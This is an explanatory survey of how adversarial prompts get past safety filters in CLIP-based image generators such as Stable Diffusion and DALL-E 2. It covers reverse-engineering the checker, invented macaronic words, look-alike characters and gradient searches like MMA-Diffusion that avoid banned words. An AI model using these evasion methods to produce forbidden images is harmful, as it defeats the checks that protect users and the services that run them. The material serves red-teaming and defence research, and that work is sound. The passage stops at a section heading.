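# Adversarial prompts that hide explicit intent from human readers in text-to-image models built on CLIP

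## How a prompt becomes a picture and where safety checks sit

A text-to-image model is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released to the public in August 2022, is one of the best known. Companies that run such models commonly forbid sexual and violent pictures and add checks to stop them. However, some prompts that do not read as sexual or violent pass the checks and still produce such pictures.

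Much of the explanation lies in the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers the rest of the image generator can use. Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes its text encoder from CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images, that OpenAI trained to give matching captions and pictures similar vectors (lists of numbers). Many later generators use other text encoders, but anyone can download Stable Diffusion and take it apart. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work up to June 2024, found that most attacks and defences used Stable Diffusion. The harmless prompt "a robin on a red teapot" shows how it works.

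### From words to vectors

The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word such as "red" is normally one token, while a rare or invented word is split into several. Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They gave its text encoder a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, converted all text to lower case and capped its length at 76 tokens. The software places a start marker before the first token and an end marker after the last.

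Each token begins with a vector that is the same in every sentence. The encoder then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a token's vector takes in information from the tokens before it, while a mask blocks information from the tokens after it. So the vector for "robin" contains no information about the teapot, the vector for "teapot" can reflect both the robin and the colour, and only the end marker's vector draws on the whole prompt.

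An encoder outputs embeddings, which are vectors that represent a token, a prompt or an image. In the version of CLIP that Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses, a text vector has 768 numbers, according to *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models* (2023). CLIP summarises a whole prompt in a single vector, the pooled embedding, which it takes from the end marker. Stable Diffusion instead passes the "non-pooled output", the full row of per-token vectors, to the next stage, according to the developers' notes in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which also cover version 1.4. Some safety filters inspect only the pooled embedding, so they check a summary of the prompt rather than the vectors used to generate the picture.

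Researchers nearly always compare two embeddings using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. If embeddings had two numbers instead of 768, "robin" might be at (3, 4), "sparrow" at (4, 3) and "teapot" at (4, −3), all with length 5. Robin and sparrow would score (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96, which means they point in nearly the same direction. Robin and teapot would score (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, which means they are at right angles. Vectors that point exactly the same way score 1, whatever their lengths.

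### What CLIP's training rewards

To train CLIP, OpenAI's researchers gathered 400 million pictures with their captions from the internet. At each step, they took a batch of 32,768 pairs, computed the cosine similarity of every picture with every caption, and adjusted both encoders so that the true pairs scored higher and the false ones lower. The team had first tried training a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly. Matching whole captions to pictures was easier and far more efficient.

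CLIP's training task, matching captions to images, also differs from reading because it never tests whether the model has worked out what the writer means. The words "robin" and "teapot" are almost always enough to pick out the photograph of a robin on a red teapot from 32,767 others. Word order would help only if the same batch held a picture of a teapot on a red robin, and batches hardly ever do. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes this point and adds that captions containing "no" or "not" are severely underrepresented in the training data.

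Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested how well CLIP uses word order. They gave it a picture with two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", and checked which caption scored higher. Guessing would give 50%. CLIP scored 61% on verbs, 56% on spatial relations and 62% on matching properties to objects. When the team shuffled the words of every caption in two standard test sets, most models became only slightly worse at finding the right picture. The title therefore compares them to a "bag of words", a collection of words without grammar.

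Later work has complicated this verdict. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, repeated the two-caption test on three sets of artificial scenes and got accuracies between 50% and 56%. They then trained a linear classifier on the text embeddings alone to name the colour or other attribute of a given object, and it was right 99% to 100% of the time on combinations absent from its training data. The text embedding therefore records which colour belongs to which object, but that information is lost when the embedding is compared with pictures. *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality* had earlier traced the problem to the text encoder, since attempts to rebuild captions from their embeddings sometimes returned the right words in the wrong order. Both findings can be true, because a coloured shape in an artificial scene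 is easier to preserve than a whole caption. The rest of an image generator learns from the text embeddings themselves, so it may pick up information that a similarity score between text and picture misses.

The encoder is also sensitive to small changes in wording. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) ran 190 search queries against about a million video stills with several versions of CLIP, then altered the queries slightly and ran them again. Adding a full stop at the end changed the ranking of the results, and synonyms and paraphrases changed it far more. They warn that this instability could make moderation inconsistent, though their experiment tested search, not image generation. If small changes in wording can move a prompt away from what a filter recognises as forbidden content, they can also move it away from the forbidden picture.

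### From vectors to a picture

The row of embeddings goes to the denoiser, the network that turns random noise into a picture step by step. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, designed this stage to work on a compressed version of the picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each, which is a 48th as many numbers. During training, the developers added noise to such grids, and the denoiser learned to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from a grid of pure noise, has the denoiser predict the noise in it, removes a portion, and repeats. The developers used 50 such steps in their evaluation. A decoder then expands the finished grid into pixels.

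The prompt enters through cross-attention, which Rombach and colleagues write as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q (the queries) comes from the cells of the half-finished grid, while K and V (the keys and values) come from the text embeddings. For each cell, the network computes how well its query matches each token's key. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key vector, keeps the scores moderate, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. The cell then receives a mixture of the tokens' values in those proportions. A cell where a beak is forming might draw mostly on "robin", and one lower down on "red" and "teapot". *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) calls this a "soft alignment" between the text and regions of the picture.

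The program also strengthens the effect of whatever the embeddings convey on the picture. As the survey by Zhang and colleagues explains, the denoiser makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the program amplifies the difference between them. The sample code on the model card uses a factor of 7.5.

None of these steps checks whether the picture is acceptable. The training pictures came from LAION-5B, a huge collection from the web. CompVis warns on the model card that this collection contains adult material and is not fit for use in products "without additional safety mechanisms". The denoiser has therefore learned to generate some of what companies forbid. It receives the prompt as embeddings and has no access to the original words.

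### Where the safety measures sit

Developers can intervene at every point of this path. A prompt filter checks the prompt before it reaches the encoder. The simplest prompt filter is a list of banned words. A more flexible one is a text classifier, a separate model that rates the prompt as safe or unsafe. Both are quick and take little computation. But Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *AEIOU* that a general-purpose text classifier has little connection with how a particular image generator will interpret the same words.

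A filter can instead check the embedding that the encoder produces from the prompt. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design in *Disciplined Diffusion*. The developer stores the embeddings of some forbidden concepts, and the filter blocks any prompt whose similarity to one of them passes a threshold. Here the filter and the image generator at least share an encoder. But an attacker only needs to keep a prompt's similarity just below the threshold, and a stricter threshold also blocks innocent prompts. Wang and colleagues plotted the pooled embeddings of more than 35,000 prompts and found considerable overlap between harmless and unsafe ones, which suggests that no threshold would separate them cleanly.

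Other measures change how the model generates pictures. Concept removal can change the text encoder, so that unsafe prompts produce different embeddings, or the denoiser, so that it no longer draws a chosen subject whatever the embeddings contain. A milder method leaves the network unchanged but steers it away from unsafe content during generation. These methods can also spoil ordinary pictures, which Wang and colleagues give as the reason most companies prefer detection.

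The output checker, a classifier that inspects the finished picture, comes last. The rules forbid certain pictures, so the picture itself is the best evidence of a violation, however the prompt was worded. However, the program must generate every picture in full before the checker can reject it.

### Stable Diffusion's original output checker

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came with an output checker but very little information about it. Most entries on CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* read "More information needed". According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card*, the developers hid the forbidden concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. Within weeks of the release, Rando, Paleka and colleagues reverse-engineered it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022).

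The checker runs the finished picture through CLIP's image encoder and computes the cosine similarity between the result and 17 stored vectors, each the CLIP text embedding of a forbidden concept. If the similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold, the user gets a black image. Three additional "special care" concepts represent depictions of children. If a picture is close to one of these, the checker lowers the other thresholds and so blocks more. Rando and colleagues identified the forbidden concepts by running lists of candidate words through CLIP and looking for matches. They recovered 15 of the 17 exactly and came very close on the other two.

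All 17 concern sex and nudity, and the checker does not look for violence. So if a prompt for a violent picture gets past this checker in a later study, its success is not evidence of how well it was disguised, because an undisguised prompt would have passed too.

The checker also blocks harmless pictures. Boykis (2022) reported a case with dolphins. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts, but it blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden. CLIP's image encoder had apparently placed the pictures of Trump closer to a forbidden concept than those of Biden. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared the original checker with two people who labelled 400 generated pictures as safe or unsafe. The checker agreed with them on 59.0% of the pictures, while OpenAI's Moderation API, a newer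 commercial classifier, agreed on 89.2%.

### Three readers and three kinds of prompt

A person, a filter and the text encoder may all process the same prompt, and any of them can interpret it differently from the others. Suppose a service forbids pictures of birds. A word list would flag "a crane lifting steel beams", though no person would object to it. "The small red-breasted visitor from every Christmas card" contains no word for a bird, but most British readers would think of a robin straight away. One has to generate the picture to find out whether the encoder's output leads to a robin too. When a study describes a prompt as hiding its intent, it therefore matters which of the three the intent is hidden from, because a word list is much easier to get past than a person.

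Wang and colleagues sort prompts into three groups. Benign prompts do not produce unsafe pictures. Explicit prompts, which they call "regular NSFW" (not safe for work), are those people write with an openly unsafe meaning. Adversarial prompts come from an attack method and are hard for humans to recognise as unsafe. The scheme is useful but a little inconsistent, since it defines the first group by the picture, the second by the wording and the third by both its origin and its effect on readers. It also has no group for an innocent prompt that accidentally produces a forbidden picture. A looser definition of the third group works better here. An adversarial prompt is one that somebody made to produce forbidden content but whose wording does not openly ask for it. Experiments can then test whether people recognise such prompts as unsafe.

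How an attacker can find such prompts depends on access. With white-box access, as the survey by Zhang and colleagues calls it, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate how a change to the prompt would shift the embedding. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit prompts and observe the results, but can learn even from a refusal which side of the filter's boundary a prompt fell on. The distinction is less sharp for generators that use CLIP. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's pretrained text encoder unchanged, so anyone who downloads CLIP has white-box access to the first stage of any service that does the same, even if the rest of the service is secret.

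### Counting successful attacks

Studies of adversarial prompts mostly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield a picture judged unsafe. Researchers can choose what counts as an attempt and what counts as unsafe. The picture depends on the starting random noise as well as the prompt, so the same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Some researchers count each picture separately. Others, as in some of the tests in *VisualErase* (2026), group several pictures into a case and count the case as a success if at least one picture is judged unsafe.

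The larger problem is that the choice of judge can decide the result. With thousands of pictures to assess, researchers usually rely on a classifier. NudeNet, the most common choice for nudity, detects exposed body parts. Q16 covers a broader range of inappropriate content, including violence. It compares the picture's CLIP embedding with a fixed set of stored ones, as *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) explains, so it is similar to Stable Diffusion's own checker, which some studies also use as a judge. In *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), the same set of prompts had a success rate of 51% according to NudeNet, 12% according to Q16 and 2% according to the Stable Diffusion checker. Part of the gap arises because the three classifiers look for different things, but a reader who saw only one of the figures could not know that.

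Results also depend on the threshold, the confidence at which a detection counts. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) sets NudeNet's threshold to 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.6 for the newer FLUX.1-dev, in each case to match earlier papers. For the same reason, it counts a man's bare chest as nudity on some sets of test prompts but not on another. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 because NudeNet raises so many false alarms at lower thresholds. Results within one table of one paper are still comparable, but these differences often make comparisons between papers unreliable.

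NudeNet's false alarms can inflate an attack's measured success rate. *VisualErase* proposes a defence and tests it against an established attack. NudeNet, at a threshold of 0.45, put the attack's success rate at 30.5%, but the rate was zero under a stricter rule that required recognisable anatomy. *TEA* (2026) likewise found that NudeNet had counted harmless pictures as successful attacks on its defence. Both results call for some caution, because a lower rate makes each paper's defence look better. NudeNet also errs in the other direction. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) found that a nudity detector missed about 12% of the nudity in generated pictures, even though the researchers had picked clear-cut examples.

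*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) provides the best evidence on the size of these effects. Four classifiers and five PhD students judged the same pictures, all generated from a published set of adversarial prompts. The students did not know which method had produced each picture. The table gives the share judged unsafe when SAFREE, an existing defence, ran with either SGF, an earlier addition, or DSC, the paper's own.

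| Judge | SAFREE with SGF | SAFREE with DSC |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 42.3% | 16.7% |
| Q16 | 43.7% | 17.4% |
| ShieldGemma2 | 51.4% | 7.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 48.7% | 6.9% |
| Human annotators | 47.9% | 13.1% |

DSC scores better under every evaluation, but the size of the improvement varies widely. It is about two and a half times with NudeNet and Q16, about seven times with the two newer safety models, and somewhat under four times with human raters. A classifier's bias can't simply be corrected for, because it changes direction. NudeNet flags fewer unsafe pictures than people do in the first column and more in the second.

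This fits with the correlation of 0.943 that *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found between the safety scores that Q16 and the general-purpose model GPT-4o gave to violent content across many settings. A high correlation means that the two models rank the settings in much the same order, but their rates can still differ in every setting.

Tests of defences can mislead in two further ways. Some designers use NudeNet both to steer the model away from nudity and to measure how well the defence worked. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) notes that this is circular and adds other models as judges. One of them, GPT-4o, refused to score some of the unsafe pictures, and the researchers counted every refusal as unsafe. The second problem is that a generator could reach an attack success rate of zero by returning a plain grey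 image for every prompt. A low rate therefore doesn't show that the model still draws what people ask for, as *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* notes.

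## Invented words that produce ordinary pictures

In 2022, two papers showed that invented words could make an image generator draw a definite subject. Both worked mainly with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which, like Stable Diffusion, relied on CLIP's text encoder but used its output differently. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) describes DALL-E 2's process as two steps, in which one network turned the text embedding into a matching image embedding and a second drew a picture from that. The subjects in both papers were harmless, mostly birds, insects and other animals.

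### Gibberish from DALL-E 2's own pictures

When a picture was supposed to include written words, DALL-E 2 often drew strings of letters that belong to no language. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, requested "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles" and used the resulting gibberish as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds.

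Other strings were less reliable. "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" produced bugs in about half the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest. When the pair joined the bird string and the bug string with the word "eating", some pictures showed birds eating bugs. Even the bird string sometimes produced flying insects when they added an art style to the prompt. They acknowledge that some gibberish produced random pictures and that finding reliable strings took a lot of experimentation.

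They conjectured that the strings are adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder, meaning inputs that a model handles in a way no person would expect. This is a more modest claim than the phrase "hidden vocabulary" suggests. If so, the encoder gives "Apoploe vesrreaitais" a vector close to the one for "bird", and the rest of the generator works normally. The obvious check is to measure the cosine similarity between the two vectors, but they did not report any measurements.

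*Image-generating AI could be creating its own strange ‘secret language,’ research suggests* (Sankaran, 2022) reports an exchange between Daras and Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst at the non-profit 80,000 Hours. Hilton objected that a word in a real language should keep its meaning from one prompt to the next, but adding "3d render" to the bug string had given him pictures of sea-related things. He also thought the researchers had been lucky with another example, in which the subtitles from a picture of two whales talking about food had produced seafood. Daras replied with a new string, "tiboer", taken from a picture of two men talking about soccer. About four in ten of the pictures it produced showed sports. This reply is weak without a count of the strings that failed, because anyone who tries enough strings will find a few that fit.

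Hilton did accept that the bird string was "definitely weird", since it gave him birds every time. Futurism's *Speak to Me* quotes his best guess, which was that this happened by chance, or just possibly because the string looks like the two-part Latin name of a species.

### Shared word pieces

*Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (Millière, 2022) gives a more exact version of the Latin explanation. CLIP's software splits rare words into tokens, including the scientific names of bird families such as Apodidae (the swifts) and Ploceidae (the weavers). "Apoploe" begins with "apo", like Apodidae, and continues with "plo", like Ploceidae. Millière suggests that these shared tokens account for at least part of the link with birds. If captions of bird photographs contained such names, training could have associated the tokens with birds, and a new word containing the same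 tokens would have some of that association.

This explanation fits the conjecture about adversarial examples, because shared pieces would tend to bring the two vectors close together, but it is probably incomplete. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?* raises the same possibility but notes that removing single letters from the gibberish seemed to corrupt the pictures in very specific ways.

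If word pieces carry associations, it should be possible to build a working word on purpose. Millière did so by joining pieces of words from several languages, a method he calls macaronic prompting. His first example uses four words for "birds":

| Language | Word | Piece |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | uccelli | ucc |
| French | oiseaux | oise |
| German | Vögel | gel |
| Spanish | pájaros | jaros |

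The fragments "ucc", "oise", "gel" and "jaros" form "uccoisegeljaros", and DALL-E 2 produced pictures of birds when given this word. None of the fragments means "bird" on its own, and "gel" is an English word with an unrelated meaning. But the encoder's vector for each fragment can reflect the fragments before it, so by "jaros" the encoder has combined four fragments whose most obvious common association is birds. This explanation is plausible, but Millière did not inspect the vectors to confirm it.

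He also cut "voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro" from the same four words without following the token boundaries, and they worked just as well, so an invented word does not need to preserve the original tokens exactly. CLIP's training data may have included so many misspelled web captions that it learned to represent a slightly misspelled word much like the correct one. CLIP does learn a good deal from spelling alone. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022) found that CLIP could match pictures of random letter strings to the strings themselves, only somewhat less well than it could with real words.

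The generator must then turn an embedding that matches no familiar word into a recognisable picture. Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*. They took the embeddings of prompts for two different nouns, such as "armour" and "spider", and had Stable Diffusion 1.4 generate ten pictures from a point between them. For 62% of the pairs, at least two of the ten pictures generated from the midpoint showed both concepts, as judged by CLIP. A text embedding therefore doesn't have to match any real prompt to produce something recognisable. The team also generated pictures for invented words such as "broin", which came out between "brain" and "bone". For these, they replaced CLIP's text encoder with one they had trained to place similar-sounding words together.

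Millière's second method, evocative prompting, uses invented words that resemble a family of real ones. Invented Latin species names produced pictures of organisms, "Woldenbüchel" produced a German or Austrian village, and "Valtorigiano" produced an old Italian town. This method gives much less control over the subject than macaronic prompting. To get flying insects, he used "flyosus wingensis", which an English speaker can more or less read. Macaronic words hide their subject better. He expects that someone who knows enough languages could work them out, but he did not test this.

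### Which words carried over to another model

Millière tried some of his words on DALL-E mini, a smaller, freely available generator. Despite the name, it has a different architecture and different training data, and its tokenizer may split words differently from CLIP's. Some words gave the same subject in both models and others did not:

| Invented word | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E mini |
|---|---|---|
| maripofarterling | butterflies | butterflies |
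| farpapmaripterling | butterflies | mushrooms |
| voiscellpajaraux | birds | houses |
| eidelucertlagarzard | lizards | houses |
| Beaussoncour | a historic French town | portraits in a 17th-century French style |

The first two words each combine pieces of the German, Italian and Spanish words for "butterfly", but only one of them worked in DALL-E mini. Its success suggests that the effect does not depend on CLIP's particular way of splitting words. The failures show how hard it is to predict what a model will do with a given word, as Millière acknowledges.

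He suggests that the houses might count as a success for evocative prompting, since both the words and the architecture look French. That may be right, but the explanation is too easy to adopt after the fact. If an invented word can count as a success when the image has the right general look but the wrong subject, very few results would count as failures.

Millière also noticed that some words worked only in DALL-E 2, while none seemed to work only in DALL-E mini. He takes this as a hint that larger models may be more vulnerable. The pattern could equally result from how he chose the words, because his main examples already worked in DALL-E 2.

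### Look-alike characters from other alphabets

Invented words look odd on the page, but a character from another alphabet can be almost impossible to spot. The Latin A, the Greek capital alpha and the Cyrillic A look the same, but computers store them under different numbers, so the text encoder receives them as different inputs.

Struppek and colleagues replaced the first letter of "A city in bright sunshine" with the Greek alpha. DALL-E 2 then drew cities with traditional Greek architecture, two of which looked like Athens. Stable Diffusion 1.5 behaved similarly, though the effect was sometimes less clear.

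They traced the effect to the text encoder with a more direct test than either paper on invented words used. They plotted CLIP's embeddings of single characters and found that each alphabet formed its own cluster. They then calculated the difference between the embeddings of non-Latin and Latin characters and added it to the embedding of an English prompt. The pictures shifted towards the culture of the added alphabet, even though the prompt's wording hadn't changed. This is good evidence that the embedding itself encodes the association between alphabet and culture.

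The team also measured whether characters from five groups (Greek, Cyrillic, Arabic, Korean and African) had embeddings closer to words for the matching culture. All five did in CLIP, but the effect was not statistically significant for any group in a version trained on a hundred languages. This is probably because CLIP was trained on mostly English captions, where Greek letters, for example, appeared mainly with pictures related to Greece. The captions used to train a multilingual encoder use those letters for all kinds of subjects.

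Struppek and colleagues retrained the encoder for 500 steps so that a prompt with a look-alike character received nearly the same embedding as the plain version. This removed almost all of the effect of the five characters they treated, and a standard measure of picture quality hardly changed. A service could also convert look-alikes to Latin letters before encoding, but this would make it less useful to people who need other alphabets for names.

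In these examples, the foreign letter changed the style or setting of the picture but not its subject, such as a city. Later work also changed letters inside the important words. *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (2023) used an automated search to choose among typing errors, look-alike letters and similar-sounding spellings, turning "a red ball on green grass" into, for example, "a rêd ball 0n green grass".

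### Whether the sound of a word matters

An invented word might also influence a picture without containing any recognisable part of a real word. In a well-known psychology experiment, people decide which of two shapes, one spiky and one round, is "kiki" and which is "bouba", and the great majority call the spiky one "kiki". Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Kiki or Bouba?*, looked for the same tendency in Stable Diffusion and an open-source version of CLIP.

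Researchers invented 648 words, half from letters that people associate with sharpness (such as "kitaki") and half from letters associated with roundness (such as "bodubo"). To score them, they added up the CLIP embeddings of ten adjectives such as "spiky" and subtracted those of ten adjectives such as "plump". This gave a direction in the embedding space from round to sharp, and each word's score was the cosine similarity between its embedding and that direction. For Stable Diffusion, they embedded the generated pictures instead of the text.

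In random pairs of one "sharp" and one "round" word, the sharp word scored higher 77% of the time in CLIP and 74% in Stable Diffusion, where chance is 50%. People found the difference harder to see. When 75 participants matched pairs of pictures to the invented words used to generate them, they were right 55% of the time, although the estimate was 78% in a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and questions. For "kiki" and "bouba" themselves, another 100 participants were right 73% of the time.

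Later tests were less favourable. Verhoef, Shahrasbi and Kouwenhoven (2024), in *What does Kiki look like?*, showed CLIP shapes like those from the human experiments and compared how well different syllables matched them. The expected pattern appeared when they used only the best match for each shape, but disappeared when they used the scores of all the syllables. Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025) used a stricter test in *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, counting an answer as correct only if CLIP matched both the round and the jagged shape in a pair. CLIP did so about 80% of the time with real adjectives, but mostly performed at chance with invented words.

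Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that the 2023 method detected regularities in English vocabulary rather than a link between sound and vision. They cite Iida and Funakura, who tried the method with Japanese models and did not find the effect. In Japanese, the supposedly sharp "p" occurs in many words for round things, such as "puyo-puyo" (fat).

This objection is serious for psychology but matters less for image generation, where a regularity in English vocabulary could still influence the picture. The negative results also come from comparing text with pictures, and CLIP can lose information from its text embeddings in that step. Sound may therefore have some effect on what a generator draws, but making an object rounder or spikier is a much smaller effect than making the generator draw a bird. *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (2025) has since reported sound associations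 in multimodal language models, which are a different kind of model from CLIP.

### How often invented words work

The invented word "uccoisegeljaros" produced pictures of birds, which is enough to prove that the effect exists. A prompt filter that only looks for known words would miss it. Millière showed sample pictures for nine further subjects without selecting the best ones, which makes his evidence stronger than a handful of striking images. But he did select the words, and neither he nor Daras and Dimakis reported how many they had tried and discarded. Their examples can't show what share of invented words would work, or how often a word that worked once would fail.

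Consistent pictures also don't prove that a word has a meaning for the model. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2025) studied how the commercial generator Midjourney handles terms it does not recognise. Midjourney always produces an image, and unrelated prompts can lead to nearly the same one, called a default image. The Tagalog word "pagpag", which names a dish made from discarded food, produced a painting of a woman with a cloud covering her face. Anyone who saw only that prompt might conclude that the word had a special meaning for the model. Default images don't explain Millière's results, because his words produced different subjects, usually the ones he intended, but they could explain some of the looser matches.

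Fraser (2026), in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, made 200 nonsense words from English sound clusters, such as "sn-" and "-oid", and measured how consistent Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures were for each. The words averaged 0.371 on a scale where 1 is perfectly consistent, against 0.209 for random controls. So the form of a word makes a measurable difference, but most invented words don't produce a stable picture. Only three words, "snudgeoid", "crashax" and "broomix", had both a perfect score and no trace in the training data.

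Fraser attributes the results to the sound clusters, but "crashax" contains "crash" and "broomix" contains "broom", so Millière's word pieces could explain those two just as well. The score also measures only whether the pictures for a word resemble one another, not whether they show a subject chosen in advance, which an attacker would need.

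## Laboratory searches for prompts that match an explicit meaning

The invented words of 2022 came from trial and error, which gives little control over the subject of the picture. From 2023, researchers instead chose a forbidden subject and had a program search for text that would produce it, mainly to test safety measures (red-teaming). Each paper states its program's objective, which is more informative than the prompts because it identifies what a safety measure has failed to cover.

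### The shared objective

Let E(p) be the embedding that the text encoder gives to a prompt p, and E(t) the embedding of a target t, such as an explicit prompt. In its simplest form, the search looks for

p* = argmax cos(E(p), E(t)), over all p in A

where "argmax" means the p with the highest value and A is the set of permitted token sequences, such as all those without a banned word. Nothing in the formula rewards grammar, or a meaning that a person could make out. A string does well if its embedding is close to the target's. The denoiser receives only embeddings, so it then has little information with which to tell the two apart.

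Suppose a service bans pictures of birds and blocks any prompt whose embedding is too similar to that of "bird". To keep the arithmetic short, let embeddings have two numbers and a length of 1, so that cosine similarity needs no division. "Bird" is at (0.8, 0.6), a nonsense string is at (0.6, 0.8) and "aeroplane" is at (0.936, 0.352). Then:

- the string scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- "aeroplane" scores 0.8 × 0.936 + 0.6 × 0.352 = 0.96

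No threshold on similarity to "bird" can separate the string from "aeroplane". A threshold of 0.95 blocks both, and a threshold of 0.97 admits both. A filter that used the whole embedding instead of a single similarity score could separate them, because they lie on opposite sides of "bird" and have a similarity of only 0.84 to each other.

The formula is only a proxy for the attacker's goal, which is the picture. A similarity of 0.96 to "bird" doesn't guarantee a picture of a bird, because "aeroplane" is just as close to "bird" as the string is but produces aeroplanes.

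### Why many texts can have nearly the same embedding

CLIP's vocabulary allows more than 10⁴⁶ sequences of ten tokens. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but the encoder gives every one an embedding. A space with 768 dimensions has room for even more well-separated directions, so the number of sequences alone doesn't prove that many of them lie close together.

CLIP's training is a better explanation, because it pulls captions for similar pictures close together. People's captions for photographs of robins vary widely and include misspellings, camera models and place names, so the encoder has to learn to ignore most of these differences. It probably ignores them in nonsensical captions too.

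Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. They studied versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which Van Gogh's painting style had been removed. Starting from random points in the embedding space, they adjusted each embedding until the model produced images in his style again, and they found a working embedding near every region they sampled. Such an embedding may not correspond to any text, but the team also searched over real tokens, and the successful prompts had embeddings far from that of "a painting in the style of van Gogh". A prompt can apparently recover a removed style without imitating the target's embedding, which is a more serious problem for a filter that measures similarity to the target than the one in the toy example.

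### Why words are harder to search than pixels

Researchers had been fooling image classifiers for years before they turned to prompts. Images are fairly easy to attack because a program can change a pixel's brightness very slightly. It uses the gradient (the slope of the objective) to find which small changes will help, and makes many of them until the attack succeeds.

A prompt can't be changed in small steps, because no token lies halfway between "robin" and "sparrow". Replacing one with the other is a large change that also alters the vectors of all later tokens. The gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, so its prediction for a replacement can be quite wrong. Trying every replacement is also impractical, because each position has 49,152 candidates and the best choice for one position depends on the others.

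Beerens and colleagues measured how much this restriction reduces an attacker's success. They used ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), a removal method that retrains the denoiser to avoid a chosen subject. After ESD removed Van Gogh's style, ordinary prompts still produced it in 3.4% of pictures. The team's word search, RECORD, raised this to 64.0%, and adjusting the embedding directly raised it to 99.8%. People who type prompts into a service can't submit embeddings, so the word search figure is the one that applies to them.

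Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting4Debugging*, got the opposite result. On a version of ESD with French horns removed, their word search succeeded for 62.6% of prompts, while freely adjusted vectors succeeded for 25.0%. Beerens and colleagues had adjusted the encoder's output, whereas Chin and colleagues adjusted the vectors of individual tokens. A free search over token vectors may settle on combinations unlike anything in the model's training, which using real tokens would prevent. Restricting the search to real words therefore doesn't always worsen the result, even though it makes the search harder.

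### Matching the embedding of a whole prompt

*MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) follows the basic formula most closely. Its target is the embedding of an entire explicit prompt, including the setting and style of the scene. Its greedy search is guided by gradients and excludes every token on a list of sensitive words.

The researchers used 1,000 explicit captions as targets and generated four pictures from each resulting prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Averaged over three automatic judges, 83% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture, and 68% of all pictures were unsafe. For comparison, they ran about 1,000 sexual prompts from I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a collection of human-written prompts that tend to produce unsafe pictures. The corresponding figures were 61% and 37%.

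The prompts also worked on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a model they were not made for, which has a different architecture and a second text encoder. On SDXL, 74% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture in four. Yang and colleagues suggest that the prompts transfer because text encoders trained on similar data learn similar features.

When the list of sensitive words included politicians' names, prompts meant to produce images of Joe Biden often produced images of Barack Obama instead. Without the name, the closest embedding the search could reach was apparently that of someone associated with him. Closeness in CLIP's embedding space reflects association, which is often sufficient to produce a broad subject such as nudity but not a particular person.

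Because this objective pulls the prompt's embedding towards that of an explicit text, a filter that checks embeddings may catch a prompt that a word list will miss, though it would also block some innocent prompts.

### Matching a concept's direction

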